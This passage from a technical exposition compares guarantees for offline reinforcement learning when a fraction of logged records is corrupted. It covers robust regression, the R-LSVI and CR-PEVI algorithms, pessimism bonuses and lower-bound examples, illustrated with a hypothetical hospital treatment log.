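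*Efficient Algorithms for Outlier-Robust Regression* (Klivans, Kothari and Meka, 2018) shows that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable for general covariates. It also gives the first polynomial-time method for false covariates and responses. *Robust Linear Regression* (Bakshi and Prasad, 2020) allows an unknown covariance and noise that depends on the covariates. Its method searches for a modified dataset that agrees with the log on a fraction 1 − ε of the records and whose moments behave as those of clean data should. A technique called sum-of-squares relaxation turns this search into a large convex problem. The method needs (d log d)^{O(k)} records and time polynomial in their number, with an exponent that grows with k. Its error is of order ε^{1−1/k} for independent noise and ε^{1−2/k} for dependent noise, and the paper proves that neither rate can be improved under its assumptions.

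Zhang and colleagues cite all three papers as examples of their oracle, but none of the three gives a general rate proportional to ε, which the parameter guarantee requires. The noise in r + V̂(s′) also usually depends on the state and action. For example, outcomes vary less for a treatment that nearly always works than for one that works half the time. With dependent noise and k = 4, Bakshi and Prasad's rate is √ε, which is 0.1 for ε = 0.01. The theorem's linear dependence on ε can instead be justified by the fact that rewards are bounded.

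### From regression error to the suboptimality gap

Let w*_h be the coefficients for which φᵀw*_h equals the true expectation of r + V̂_{h+1}(s′). Since feature vectors have length at most one, the error in Q̂_h at any state-action pair is at most ‖ŵ_h − w*_h‖, and clipping cannot increase it. The suboptimality gap is at most 2H times the largest such error, because each step's error can contribute once along the optimal policy's path and once along the learned policy's. Full coverage keeps both contributions small, so the algorithm needs no bonus.

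The noise in the response has two sources. The reward has noise of size σ, and V̂_{h+1}(s′), which lies between 0 and H, has a standard deviation of at most H/2. So γ is at most σ + H/2, which Zhang and colleagues round up to σ + H. With N/H records in each part, their theorem says that, with high probability and up to a constant,

SubOpt ≤ √( (σ+H)²H³poly(d) / (ξ²N) ) + (σ+H)H²ε/ξ.

The first term shrinks as 1/√N. The second remains even with infinite data, as the lower bound of order dHε says some loss must.

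Multiplying the parameter guarantee by 2H gives (σ+H)Hε/ξ, which has one fewer factor of H than the theorem. The extra factor would cover the case where all εN false records land in the same part and make up a fraction Hε of it. Adding up the errors of the individual steps makes that factor unnecessary. If part h has a corrupted fraction ε_h, the fractions sum to Hε however the false records are distributed, so the summed error is still of order (σ+H)Hε/ξ. Nika and colleagues, who write κ for ξ, obtain this smaller power of H in their theorem for two-player games.

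The best possible coverage is ξ = 1/d, because the d eigenvalues of the feature covariance sum to the average squared length of a feature vector, which is at most 1. With this coverage and σ no larger than H, the permanent term is of order dH³ε as Zhang and colleagues state it, and dH²ε after summing over steps. Both depend on d and ε as the lower bound does, but exceed it by factors of H² and H, respectively.

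No gap can exceed H, so the theorem's bound is informative only if its permanent term is below H. Ignoring constants, this requires ε to be less than ξ/(H(σ+H)), or ξ/(σ+H) for the summed version. Both thresholds are much smaller than ξ, the level above which the adversary can falsify every record of the rarest pair in a tabular log.

For the hospital log, let H = 5, ξ = 0.05 and σ = 0.5. The permanent term is then 2,750ε as stated and 550ε after summing. Since the largest possible gap is 5, the bounds are informative only up to about 18 and 90 false records in 10,000, respectively, and neither is informative for a log with 300. With 10,000 records, the sampling term alone is about 12 before counting poly(d). Reducing it to 0.4 would take about ten million records.

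### The same data with ordinary least squares

In a tabular log, least squares gives each pair its average response. Regression with absolute errors, which is the limit of Huber regression as its threshold shrinks, gives each pair its median. Suppose severe patients on drug B have a true mean benefit of 0.6 at the last step, with normal noise of standard deviation 0.5, and the true benefit of drug A is 0.4. An adversary alters 50 of the 500 records for severe patients on B, so ε = 0.005. After the random split, about 10 of the 100 such records in each part are false. Leaving sampling error aside, the estimates for drug B are:

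| False rewards | Least squares | Median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Ten entries of 0 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Ten entries of −1,000 | −99.5 | 0.53 |

With the extreme entries, the algorithm chooses drug A if it uses least squares but still chooses drug B if it uses the median. The two methods do about equally well with the ordinary-looking entries.

Zhang and colleagues give a formula for how far false rewards and next states can shift a least-squares prediction when the states and actions are correct. If each false target is wrong by at most 2H, the shift is at most 2Hε/ξ. The same reasoning extends to false states and actions. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, deleting a fraction ε of the true records and adding as many false ones shifts the coefficients by at most 2Hε/(ξ − ε), apart from sampling error. So when the range of rewards is known, clipping impossible values gives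 least squares an error proportional to ε/ξ without a robust method. Bakshi and Prasad's lower bounds are consistent with this because their examples allow data that become more extreme as ε shrinks.

Under full coverage, robust regression mainly adds protection against rewards with no known bound. It may also have better constants, but it cannot improve the dependence on d or ε in the worst case.

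### Whether anyone needs to know ε

Zhang and colleagues say that R-LSVI needs neither ε nor ξ under full coverage, provided that the oracle doesn't. Nika and colleagues say that their version does not need ε because its bonus is zero, but later write that the robust least-squares oracle does need it. The first statement covers only R-LSVI's own steps, which do not depend on ε. The published regression methods do depend on it. Pensia and colleagues use ε, or an upper bound on it, to set their filter, and Bakshi and Prasad include it in the constraints of their search.

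A general procedure from *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level* (Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar, 2022) can remove the need to know the corrupted fraction. It runs a robust method several times with different guesses of the fraction, such as 8%, 4%, 2% and 1%. Let f(β) be the error bound that holds when the guess β is at least the true fraction. The procedure picks the smallest guess β̂ whose estimate is within f(β) + f(β̂) of the estimate for every larger guess β. If the true fraction is 1.5%, the 2% guess always passes this test, so the procedure picks 2% or 1%. The chosen estimate is then within 2f(2%) of the 2% estimate, and therefore within 3f(2%) of the truth.

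The procedure requires the function f as an input, and here f depends on γ and ξ. Jain and colleagues prove that, for estimating a mean, no procedure can fully adapt when both ε and the scale of the noise are unknown. A known range of rewards limits γ, and one can estimate ξ from the log. Jain and colleagues leave regression to future work, but their argument for the procedure uses only distances between estimates, so it applies to any method with the parameter guarantee. Clipped least squares is simpler because it has no setting that depends on ε.

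A wrong guess may also matter less in practice than in the proofs. In simulations of mean estimation with 20% of the data corrupted, *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025) reports that the performance of most methods stayed almost the same across guesses from 1% to 46%. One method, PGD, did worse when the guess was too low.

So a learner under full coverage can do without ε, because it needs only an estimate. Stating how accurate that estimate is would be much harder. Luo and Gao (2024), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*, study the mean of a normal distribution under Huber's contamination model. The median can be computed without knowing ε, and its error is of order 1/√n + ε, where n is the number of samples. But if ε is known only to be at most 5%, the shortest valid confidence interval has a length of order 1/√log n + 1/√log(1/ε).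 With a million clean samples, 1/√n is 0.001 and 1/√log n is about 0.27. The interval has to be this wide even though every sample is clean, because the statistician cannot rule out contamination. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions*, prove that not knowing ε forces a similar widening in any dimension. *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination* (2025) describes the same contrast for linear regression, where estimates can adapt to an unknown ε, but turning an error bound into an interval requires knowing ε. A pessimistic bonus is a kind of error bar, so it has this difficulty, while R-LSVI without a bonus does not.

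### How often real logs have full coverage

Zhang and colleagues call full coverage a strong assumption that offline data often fail to meet, and Nika and colleagues call it "a very strong requirement". Neither paper measures ξ on a real log, but it would often be small. If clinicians always follow the same rule, each condition appears with only one drug, and ξ is zero in a tabular model. Good clinicians also avoid treatments they believe to be harmful, so those treatments are missing from the records. A trial that assigns drugs at random fills such gaps, but ξ is still small when a condition is rare. If one patient in 1,000 has the condition and there are two drugs, the less common of the two condition-drug pairs makes up at most 0.05% of the data.

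Linear features can help, since the data need to cover only d directions, but correlated features reduce ξ. Suppose a model has two features, each with mean zero and variance 0.5. If they are uncorrelated, ξ is 0.5. If they are two blood pressure readings with a correlation of 0.95, ξ is 0.025. Dropping one reading would restore coverage but might make the linear model inaccurate.

Anyone with a log can compute the smallest eigenvalue of its feature covariance. Since false records have features of length at most one, corrupting a fraction ε of the records can raise or lower this eigenvalue by at most ε. If the eigenvalue is 0.05 and at most 1% of the records are false, the clean data had coverage of at least 0.04, apart from sampling error. Zhang and colleagues assume coverage in the clean data, while Nika and colleagues assume it in the corrupted data, but for the same reason this difference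 matters little when ε is small compared with ξ.

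## Guarantees when the data cover only one good policy

Without full coverage, R-LSVI needs a bonus. Suppose only 30 of the hospital's 10,000 records are for mild patients on drug B, and all 30 falsely list an improvement. Robust regression cannot correct these records, because the log has no accurate records of mild patients on drug B. An algorithm that picks the drug with the highest estimate would give drug B to every mild patient, despite thousands of sound records on drug A.

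Pessimism prevents this by lowering the estimate for drug B until drug A looks better. Zhang and colleagues prove that R-LSVI with a bonus has a guarantee against any comparison policy with a finite κ. The bonus has to reflect how well the data support each pair, but the algorithm can measure this only from the corrupted log.

### Computing the bonus from false records

On clean data the bonus is proportional to √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), where Λ measures how much data the log has in each feature direction. False states and actions can distort Λ. Invented records make a state-action pair's bonus too small, and deleted records make it too large.

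Zhang and colleagues correct for both by adding ε to the covariance in every direction. With m = N/H records in part h of the log, they define

Λ_h = (3/5) · [ (1/m) Σ φφᵀ + (ε + λ)I ].

The sum runs over those m records, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small allowance for sampling error, of order dH log(N/δ)/N. Leaving out a constant and the terms that vanish as the log grows, the bonus is

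Γ_h(s, a) = ((σ+H) + 2H√d) · √ε · √(φᵀΛ_h⁻¹φ).

In a tabular log, the correction adds ε to each pair's share of the data. In the hospital log, severe patients on drug B have a true share of 0.05. An adversary may replace 3% of the records, so ε is 0.03. If it deletes 300 of this pair's records, the share falls to 0.02, and the correction brings it back to 0.05. If it adds 300 instead, the share rises to 0.08, and the correction raises it to 0.11. The corrected share therefore always lies between the true share ν and ν + 2ε, apart from sampling error.

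The correction also keeps the adversary from gaining by inventing records of treatments that nobody received. If the log had no true records of severe patients on B and the adversary invented 300, the corrected share would be 0.06 and the bonus would be at least about 1.8H√d. The coefficients of the true values have length at most H√d, and one can impose the same limit on the fitted coefficients, so no fitted value exceeds H√d. Subtracting the bonus therefore gives a negative number, which clipping raises to zero.

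### The two steps of the proof

The proof begins by showing that the bonus is at least as large as the regression error at every pair. This step uses the oracle's prediction guarantee:

(ŵ − w*)ᵀΣ_ν(ŵ − w*) ≤ (σ+H)²ε, plus sampling error.

To control the error in rare directions too, Zhang and colleagues replace Σ_ν with A = Σ_ν + (2ε + λ)I, which gives every direction some weight. Because the coefficients have bounded length, this raises the limit by only about εH²d. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then bounds the error at a single pair:

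|φᵀ(ŵ − w*)| ≤ √((ŵ − w*)ᵀA(ŵ − w*)) · √(φᵀA⁻¹φ).

The factor containing ŵ − w* is of order (σ+H)√ε + H√d√ε, which is why the bonus has that coefficient. The other factor depends on the clean covariance, which the algorithm cannot compute. But false records can raise the measured covariance by at most ε in any direction, so Λ_h is no larger than A in any direction, and √(φᵀΛ_h⁻¹φ) is no smaller than √(φᵀA⁻¹φ). The bonus computed from Λ_h is therefore large enough.

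Once the bonus is valid, the argument for clean data applies, and the suboptimality gap is at most twice the expected bonus along the comparison policy's path. It remains to show that this expectation is not too large. Deleting records lowers the measured covariance by at most ε in any direction, and the added ε makes up for it. Up to a constant, Λ_h is therefore at least Σ_ν + λI. By the definition of κ, the comparison policy's covariance is at most κΣ_ν, which gives

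E_π̃[ √(φᵀΛ_h⁻¹φ) ] ≤ √( 5κ · tr(Σ_ν(Σ_ν + λI)⁻¹) ) ≤ √(5dκ).

The trace is a sum of d terms x/(x + λ), one for each eigenvalue x of Σ_ν, and each term is at most 1. A direction with no data contributes zero, and if κ is finite, the comparison policy does not use that direction either. The bound therefore does not depend on the uniform coverage ξ.

### The size of the guarantee

Up to constants and logarithms, the result is

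SubOpt ≤ (σ+H)√(H³κ)·poly(d)/√N + ((σ+H)H + H²√d)·√(dκε).

If σ is no larger than H, the second, permanent term is of order H²d√(κε). One factor of H comes from the size of the learning targets and the other from adding up errors over H steps. One factor of √d comes from the trace and the other from the coefficient vector, whose length can reach H√d. If that length is of order H regardless of d, the term is of order H²√(dκε). Tran and colleagues list the term as H³√(dκε) in a comparison that uses a different scaling.

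For the hospital, with H = 5, d = 4 and σ = 0.5, the permanent term is about 60 for the policy that gives B to severe patients and about 32 for the policy that always gives A. Both are far above the largest possible gap, which is 5. Ignoring constants, the bound is informative only up to 2 false records in 10,000 for the policy that uses B and 7 in 10,000 for the policy that always gives A. The term is proportional to the square root of the number of false records, so cutting that number a hundredfold shrinks the term only tenfold.

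The algorithm doesn't need κ, but it needs ε, or an upper bound on it, for both the covariance and the bonus. No method can avoid this requirement entirely, as the two-armed bandit example showed. An overestimate keeps the guarantee valid but weakens it. If the assumed fraction is four times the true one, the permanent term doubles.

### An older bonus proportional to ε

Lykouris and colleagues had used a different bonus in 2019 for online learning with corrupted data. As Zhang and colleagues write it, without constants, it is Hε√(φᵀΛ⁻²φ), compared with H√ε·√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) for their own. In a tabular log, these are Hε/ν and H√(ε/ν), where ν is the pair's share of the data. For ε = 0.01:

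| Share ν | Zhang and colleagues: H√(ε/ν) | Lykouris and colleagues: Hε/ν | Largest possible shift in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.45H | 0.2H | 0.2H |
| 0.01 | H | H | H |
| 0.001 | 3.16H | 10H | H |

The last column assumes that learning targets lie between 0 and H and that the states and actions are uncorrupted. The older bonus is smaller when ν exceeds ε and larger when ν is below ε. The second case makes no difference in a tabular log, because both bonuses then exceed H and clipping sets the estimate to zero.

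The comparison between the two bonuses changes with general linear features. Suppose the algorithm uses least squares and each false target is wrong by at most H. Define the influence of record i on the prediction at φ as |φᵀΛ⁻¹φ_i|. The adversary does the most damage by falsifying the εm records with the greatest influence, which shifts the prediction by Hε times their average influence. The two bonuses come from different bounds on this average. Since feature vectors have length at most one, no influence exceeds √(φᵀΛ⁻²φ), which gives the older bonus. The root-mean-square influence over the whole log is at most √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), so the average over any fraction ε of the records is at most √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ)/√ε, which gives the bonus of order √ε.

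For example, suppose that one feature is always 0.99 and another is 0.01 or −0.01 equally often. The second feature has little variance, so √(φᵀΛ⁻²φ) is about 100, while √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) is only √2. With ε = 0.01, the older bonus is H, and the bonus from Zhang and colleagues is 0.14H. The largest influence is 2, so the adversary can shift a prediction by at most 0.02H.

Zhang and colleagues compared the bonuses in a simulation with three features, a million records, ε = 0.01 and H = 1. They drew the features from a truncated normal distribution and gradually reduced the variance in one direction. For each setting, they averaged the bonuses over 1,000 test points and compared them with the largest shift that an adversary could cause by changing rewards and next states. The older bonus was only slightly above the largest shift under good coverage, but it grew rapidly as coverage worsened. The older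 bonus eventually levels off at a height proportional to the number of records, so collecting more data makes it worse. The newer bonus stayed stable throughout but was looser under good coverage, so neither was tight over the whole range.

This stability also matters for online learning. In linear MDPs, Lykouris and colleagues' algorithm tolerates a corrupted fraction of order T^(−3/4) over T episodes. Zhang and colleagues say that substituting their own bonus increases this fraction to order T^(−1/2), the same as in the tabular case.

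The largest possible shift, which Zhang and colleagues use only for comparison, is one candidate for a tighter bonus. If ε is known, a learner can compute it by sorting the records by influence and adding up the εm largest values. Up to constants, it is never larger than either bonus, but it is valid only if the states and actions are uncorrupted and the targets have a known range.

### Order ε in a tabular log

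In a tabular log with rewards between 0 and 1, a short argument removes the square root, even if states and actions may be false. Let ν′ be a state-action pair's share of the corrupted log, and let the algorithm subtract a bonus of Hε/ν′ from the pair's average. We ignore sampling error and assume that about a fraction ε of the records in each part of the random split are false. The adversary can then shift the average by at most Hε/ν′, however it combines additions and deletions, so the bonus is valid.

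At each pair, the contribution to the gap is at most twice the bonus, and never more than H. If ν is at least 3ε, then ν′ is at least two thirds of ν, and twice the bonus is at most 3Hε/ν. If ν is smaller than 3ε, then 3Hε/ν is already larger than H. So 3Hε/ν is an upper limit in both cases, and adding it up over the comparison policy's path gives

SubOpt ≤ 3H²ε · Σ (policy's share / data's share) ≤ 3H²dκε.

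The sum covers the pairs that the comparison policy uses. In the hospital log, the ratios add up to 6.5 for the policy that gives B to severe patients and about 2.26 for the policy that always gives A. The bound is therefore informative up to about 100 false records for the first policy and 295 for the second, compared with 2 and 7 for the general theorem. The limits of 100 and 295 already include the constant factor, which the limits of 2 and 7 leave out.

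The general theorem gives such a loose bound here because it starts from an average squared error of order H²ε. An average of that size allows an error of H√(ε/ν) at a pair with share ν, which is more than an adversary can cause when ν is larger than ε.

### What two-player games add

Nika and colleagues report rates of order ε beyond the tabular case, in two-player zero-sum Markov games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. The suboptimality gap is the total that the two players could gain if each switched to a best response. The data must cover each player's equilibrium strategy against every strategy of the opponent. A constant c₁, at most 1, measures this coverage and plays the role of 1/κ. Leaving out reward noise, they state these permanent terms:

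| What the adversary may alter | Where coverage holds | Permanent term |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and next states | Log as given | H²√d·ε/√c₁ |
| Whole records | Clean data | H²d·√ε/√c₁ |
| Whole records, with feature vectors of length at least c₂ | Clean data | H²d^{3/2}·ε/(c₁c₂) |

None of these results applies directly to one player with single-policy coverage. If the second player has only one action, the coverage condition requires the data to cover every policy of the first player. The proof method transfers more easily, because with one player the gap depends only on the expected bonus along the comparison policy's path.

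When the states and actions are true, the log's covariance needs no correction, which removes one source of √ε. The other source is the regression error. Nika and colleagues use SCRAM for the regression, and the formal guarantee in their appendix bounds its root-mean-square prediction error at order ε if each response is falsified at random with probability ε. An adversary who chooses the records can do more harm by falsifying every reward for a state-action pair that makes up a fraction ε of the data. An error of H on that fraction gives a root-mean-square error of H√ε. The proof therefore carries over to one player when the false responses are randomly scattered, as with faulty software, but it doesn't establish the order-ε rate under ε-contamination.

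When the adversary may alter whole records, false features can increase the squared regression error by as much as εH²d. Zhang and colleagues' correction increases it by the same amount and leads to the same √ε. For one player, Nika and colleagues' result therefore adds nothing to Zhang and colleagues' theorem. Its proof also has a gap, because Nika and colleagues do not add ε to the covariance. If the adversary deletes all the data in a direction that holds a share ε of the dataset, the bonus in that direction grows without limit as the dataset grows, but the proof relies on deletion changing the average bonus only slightly. Adding ε in every direction, as Zhang and colleagues do, repairs this step.

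The result in the last row of the table would be the most important if it held generally. Its condition on feature lengths is hardly a restriction, because transition probabilities in a linear Markov game sum to one, and this, together with the limits that Nika and colleagues place on the model's parameters, already forces every feature vector to have length at least 1/√d. The result would therefore give a bound of order ε, with a worse dependence on the dimension d, for every game they consider.

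To obtain order ε, Nika and colleagues use a bonus proportional to √(φᵀΛ⁻²φ), the same form that Lykouris and colleagues use. They then bound this square root by φᵀΛ⁻¹φ/c₂, whose average is easy to control. That inequality holds in a tabular log but can fail badly in general. In the example with features 0.99 and ±0.01, the left side is about 100 and the right side about 2. The proof also relies on the faulty step about deleted data. It therefore does not establish order ε for general linear features, with one player or two.

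### Whether the square root is necessary

No paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to have closed the distance between √ε and ε. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, use Zhang and colleagues' corrected covariance for several players and, like Tran and colleagues, still obtain √ε. They cite √ε as the rate for two-player games as well, and call it an open question whether weaker coverage implies a larger lower bound. (Ye and colleagues have a rate linear in ζ, but they measure coverage differently.)

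For one player and coverage measured by κ, a small example shows that the square root is necessary. Suppose a log contains patients who each took one of three pure substances: 1% took drug A, 49.5% drug C, and 49.5% an inactive filler. Drug C always works and the filler never does. Drug A either always works or never works, but its records all show failures. An adversary who may alter 1% of the log could have produced these failures by rewriting every success. As in the earlier lower bounds, the adversary can alter enough records about half the time, and nearly always if A's share is slightly below 1%.

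The policy has to choose between two diluted tablets, and benefits are proportional to the ingredients:

| | 10% A, 90% filler | 5% C, 95% filler |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit if A works | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Benefit if A does not work | 0 | 0.05 |
| κ of always choosing this tablet | 2.6 | 1.8 |

Either choice may lose 0.05, and the log does not contain enough information to determine which is right. Let A's share and the adversary's budget both be ε, and let one tablet contain a fraction √ε of A and the other a fraction √ε/2 of C. The possible loss is then √ε/2, while κ stays below 3 for both tablets. For ε = 0.0001, the loss is 0.005, but κε is less than 0.0003. Since d = 3 and H = 1 throughout, no bound of the form κε times a function of d and H can hold for all ε. If the first tablet instead contains a fraction √(κε) of A and the other half as much C, the loss is √(κε)/2 and the condition number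 is at most κ + 2. Zhang and colleagues' bound therefore has the best possible dependence on both κ and ε, up to constants and logarithms, though its dependence on d and H might be improved.

In this example, the adversary alters only rewards, the method may know ε, and every feature vector has length at least 1/√3. The order-ε rates for games therefore cannot extend to single-player problems under single-policy coverage if the adversary may choose which records to falsify. A tighter bonus would not help in this worst case, although it could help on many ordinary logs.

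The example is consistent with the tabular bound of order ε because neither tablet appears in the log. The method has to extrapolate from pure drug A, and all the evidence about that drug may be false. If 5,000 of 10,000 records came from patients on the tablet with 10% A, a working drug would produce about 500 records showing a benefit, and the adversary could erase only 100 of them. Stronger conditions that require the comparison policy's own actions to be common in the log might therefore allow a bound of order ε in linear models too.

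## Guarantees from giving uncertain records less weight

R-LSVI limits the harm from false records by replacing least squares with robust regression. Ye and colleagues keep least squares but give less weight to records from thinly covered parts of the log, where a single false record can do the most damage. Their method also works without linear features, since it can fit values with any class of functions ℱ, such as neural networks of a given size. The theory assumes that ℱ contains the optimal action values, and also the true expectation of r + g(s′) for every function g with values between 0 and 1.

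As before, their adversary alters only rewards and next states, ζ is the cumulative corruption, and an episode earns at most 1.

### Noise cancels but corruption adds up

With a single step (H = 1), record i has a state-action pair z_i and a response y_i = f̄(z_i) + ζ_i + e_i, where f̄ is the true value function, ζ_i the corruption and e_i ordinary noise. Let f̂ be the least-squares fit and Δ_i = f̂(z_i) − f̄(z_i) its error. Since f̂ fits the log at least as well as f̄ does,

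Σ Δ_i² ≤ 2 Σ Δ_i e_i + 2 Σ Δ_i ζ_i.

In the noise term, positive and negative errors largely cancel, so the term is of order ln 𝒩. Here 𝒩 (written N by Ye and colleagues) is the covering number, the number of functions needed to approximate every member of ℱ closely. The corruption term need not cancel, because an adversary can give every ζ_i the same sign as Δ_i. Errors are at most 1, so this term can reach 2ζ. The confidence radius, an upper limit on √(ΣΔ_i²), is therefore of order √(ζ + ln 𝒩).

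Weighted regression instead minimises Σ (f(z_i) − y_i)²/σ_i², so that record i has weight 1/σ_i². Ye and colleagues aim for

σ_i² = max(1, u_i/α), where u_i is the largest value, over f and f′ in ℱ, of |f(z_i) − f′(z_i)| / √(λ + Σ_j (f(z_j) − f′(z_j))²/σ_j²).

The uncertainty u_i measures how far two functions can disagree at z_i while nearly agreeing on the log as a whole. In a linear model, u_i is at most √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), where Λ is the weighted sum of φφᵀ. The effective number of records in the direction φ is 1/(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ). The constant λ is for regularisation, and α sets the level of uncertainty above which a record loses weight.

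Let L = Σ Δ_i²/σ_i² be the weighted squared error. The definition of the weights implies |Δ_i|/σ_i² ≤ α√(λ + L), so the corruption term is at most 2αζ√(λ + L). L is therefore at most of order ln 𝒩 + αζ√L, and the confidence radius √L is of order αζ + √ln 𝒩. For a fixed α, this radius grows linearly with ζ, which is faster than √ζ, but the learner can choose α. With α = √ln 𝒩/ζ, the radius is about 2√ln 𝒩, almost as small as on clean data. However, the bonus is larger wherever records lose weight.

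The method bases its weights only on the logged states and actions and does not try to identify false records, so a true record from a rarely sampled state-action pair loses as much weight as a false one from the same pair.

### Computing the weights

An online learner can set the weights one at a time as data arrive. An offline learner has the whole log at once, and each weight depends on all the others, so Ye and colleagues compute the weights iteratively. They start with every σ_i² = 1, compute the uncertainties, update every σ_i² by the formula above, and repeat until no σ_i² more than doubles in a round.

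Lower weights make the log less informative, which raises the uncertainties, so σ_i² can only increase from round to round. It also cannot exceed max(1, 1/(α√λ)). Ye and colleagues conclude that the process converges and that the result is within a factor of two of satisfying the formula, which is accurate enough for the confidence-radius argument.

They do not say how quickly the procedure stops, but few rounds are enough. If no σ_i² grows by more than a factor of ρ in one round, the denominator shrinks by at most a factor of √ρ in the next, so no σ_i² grows by more than a factor of √ρ in that round. Even if some σ_i² grew a millionfold in the first round, the procedure would stop by the sixth.

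### A log with one common and one rare direction

Suppose a log has 990 records along one feature direction and 10 along another at right angles to it. Let α = 0.1, and ignore regularisation. The common direction has an uncertainty of 1/√990, or about 0.03, which is below α, so its records keep a weight of 1. In the rare direction the uncertainty starts at 1/√10, or about 0.32, and the updates proceed as follows:

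| Round | σ² of each rare record | Weight | Effective number of rare records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 0.32 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 5.62 | 0.18 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 7.50 | 0.13 | 1.3 |
| Fixed point | 10 | 0.10 | 1 |

The process stops after the second round because 5.62 is less than twice 3.16. At the fixed point, ten records together count as one. In general, m records along a direction that no other records share count as α²m² records when m is below 1/α² (100 here), and keep their full weight otherwise.

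The estimate along the rare direction doesn't change. That direction has its own coefficient, and its ten records all have the same weight, so their weighted average equals their ordinary average. If all ten are false, the estimate is as wrong as before. Only the confidence bound changes, which changes the amount of pessimism.

To see the effect on the bonus, take ln 𝒩 = 1 and ζ = 10, which gives α = 0.1, and leave out constants. The radius is √11, or about 3.3, without weights and 2 with them. The bonus is the radius times the uncertainty:

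| | Common direction | Rare direction |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus without weights | 0.11 | 1.05 |
| Bonus with weights, at the fixed point | 0.06 | 2 |

Values lie between 0 and 1, so the rare direction gets a pessimistic value of zero in either case. This is reasonable, because a total corruption of 10 can completely falsify all ten records. Weighting helps in the common direction, where the bonus falls by about 40%.

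The same calculation for any m gives a bonus of twice the larger of √(ln 𝒩/m) and ζ/m. The term √(ln 𝒩/m) is ordinary sampling error, and ζ/m is the most that corruption can shift an average of m records. Without weights, the bonus is √((ζ + ln 𝒩)/m). For ζ = 100 and m = 10,000, the bonus is 0.02 with weights and 0.1 without them. In a tabular log, weighting therefore produces the bonus proportional to ε/ν that gave a rate of order ε in the previous section.

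Weights can change the estimate itself when common and rare records share a coefficient. Suppose the true relation is y = wx with w = 1, and the log has 990 correct records at x = 0.1 and ten corrupted records at x = 1, all with y recorded as 0. Ordinary least squares estimates w as 0.50. With α = 0.1, the weight of each corrupted record settles at 0.37, and the estimate rises to 0.73.

### The algorithm

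Ye and colleagues combine the weights with the pessimistic value iteration of Jin and colleagues and call the result CR-PEVI (corruption-robust pessimistic value iteration). Starting from V̂_{H+1} = 0, it does the following at each step h from H down to 1:

1. Compute the weights from the states and actions logged at step h.
2. Fit f̂_h to the responses r + V̂_{h+1}(s′) by weighted least squares.
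3. Form a confidence set of all functions in ℱ whose weighted squared distance from f̂_h over the log, plus λ, is at most β_h². The radius β_h is a constant times αζ_h + √ln(H𝒩/δ), where ζ_h is the corruption at step h and δ the allowed probability of failure.
4. Compute a bonus b_h(s, a) by the formula for u_i, with z_i replaced by (s, a) and the two functions restricted to the confidence set.
5. Set Q̂_h = max(0, f̂_h − β_h b_h), and in each state take the action with the largest Q̂_h.

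Unlike R-LSVI, CR-PEVI does not split the data at random, so the proof must cover every value function the algorithm might produce. Ye and colleagues assume that the possible bonus functions have a bounded covering number. They note that practical algorithms seldom use this bonus because it is unstable. Their neural-network version, UWMSG, instead estimates uncertainty from the disagreement among several networks.

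### Two forms of the theorem

The main theorem sets α = H√ln 𝒩/ζ and has two forms, which need different kinds of coverage. The first holds with high probability and up to logarithms:

SubOpt ≤ H√(CC_σ · ln 𝒩/n) + ζ · CC_σ/n.

The weighted coverage coefficient CC_σ is the largest value over steps h of the expectation of n·b_h²/σ_h² along the optimal policy's path, where σ_h²(s, a) = max(1, b_h(s, a)/α). Because the expectation is taken only along this path, CC_σ measures a form of single-policy coverage. However, the weights depend on α, which depends on ζ, so CC_σ can grow with the corruption, and the second term is not necessarily linear in ζ.

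The second form replaces CC_σ with a constant that does not depend on the weights:

SubOpt ≤ H√(ln 𝒩/(ξ_F n)) + ζ/(ξ_F n).

The guarantee requires what Ye and colleagues call a well-explored dataset. For any two functions f and f′ in ℱ, the average of (f − f′)² over the log must be at least ξ_F (C(ℱ, μ) in their notation) times the largest value of (f − f′)² at any state and action. Two functions that nearly agree on the log therefore cannot differ much anywhere. In a tabular log, ξ_F is the share of records at the rarest state-action pair, and in a linear model the uniform coverage ξ can serve as ξ_F. With the best possible coverage, of order 1/d, the bound becomes Hd^{3/2}/√n + dζ/n, and its second term matches the lower bound of Ye and colleagues.

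Ye and colleagues describe the assumption in their abstract as single-policy coverage, but this fits only the first form. The rate of ζ/n with a fixed constant assumes something close to full coverage. Tran and colleagues also list the result under uniform coverage in their comparison of earlier work, with the same order as R-LSVI, H³√d·ε/ξ on their scaling.

### Where the weights help

If the dataset is well explored, ordinary least squares achieves the rate in the second form without weights. Let D be the largest error of f̂ at any state and action. This assumption gives ΣΔ_i² ≥ nξ_F D², and the corruption term is at most 2ζD. If we ignore noise, nξ_F D² ≤ 2ζD, so D ≤ 2ζ/(nξ_F). The earlier bound of √ζ was loose because it allowed every Δ_i to be as large as 1. With full coverage the algorithm also needs no bonus, and adding up the errors over the steps gives a bound of the same order as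 the theorem's. This version can be run without knowing ζ.

The proof by Ye and colleagues is consistent with this. In it, every weight equals 1 unless ζ exceeds H√(nξ_F ln 𝒩), the same threshold above which the corruption term exceeds the sampling term. For the hospital log, with n = 2,000, ξ = 0.05 and ln 𝒩 taken as d² = 16, that threshold is 200. The sampling term alone is then 2, twice the largest possible gap on this scale, and bringing it below 1 would take more than 8,000 patients.

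Weights are therefore useful mainly under partial coverage. In a tabular log, the ratio b²/σ² equals 1/m for a pair with m records, whether or not those records were given less weight. CC_σ is then the policy's share divided by the data's share, summed over the pairs that the optimal policy uses. If the optimal policy gives drug B to severe patients, this sum is the 6.5 found earlier, compared with 1/ξ = 20. So in a tabular log, the first form gives a rate linear in ζ under single-policy coverage.

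### Why true states and actions are not enough

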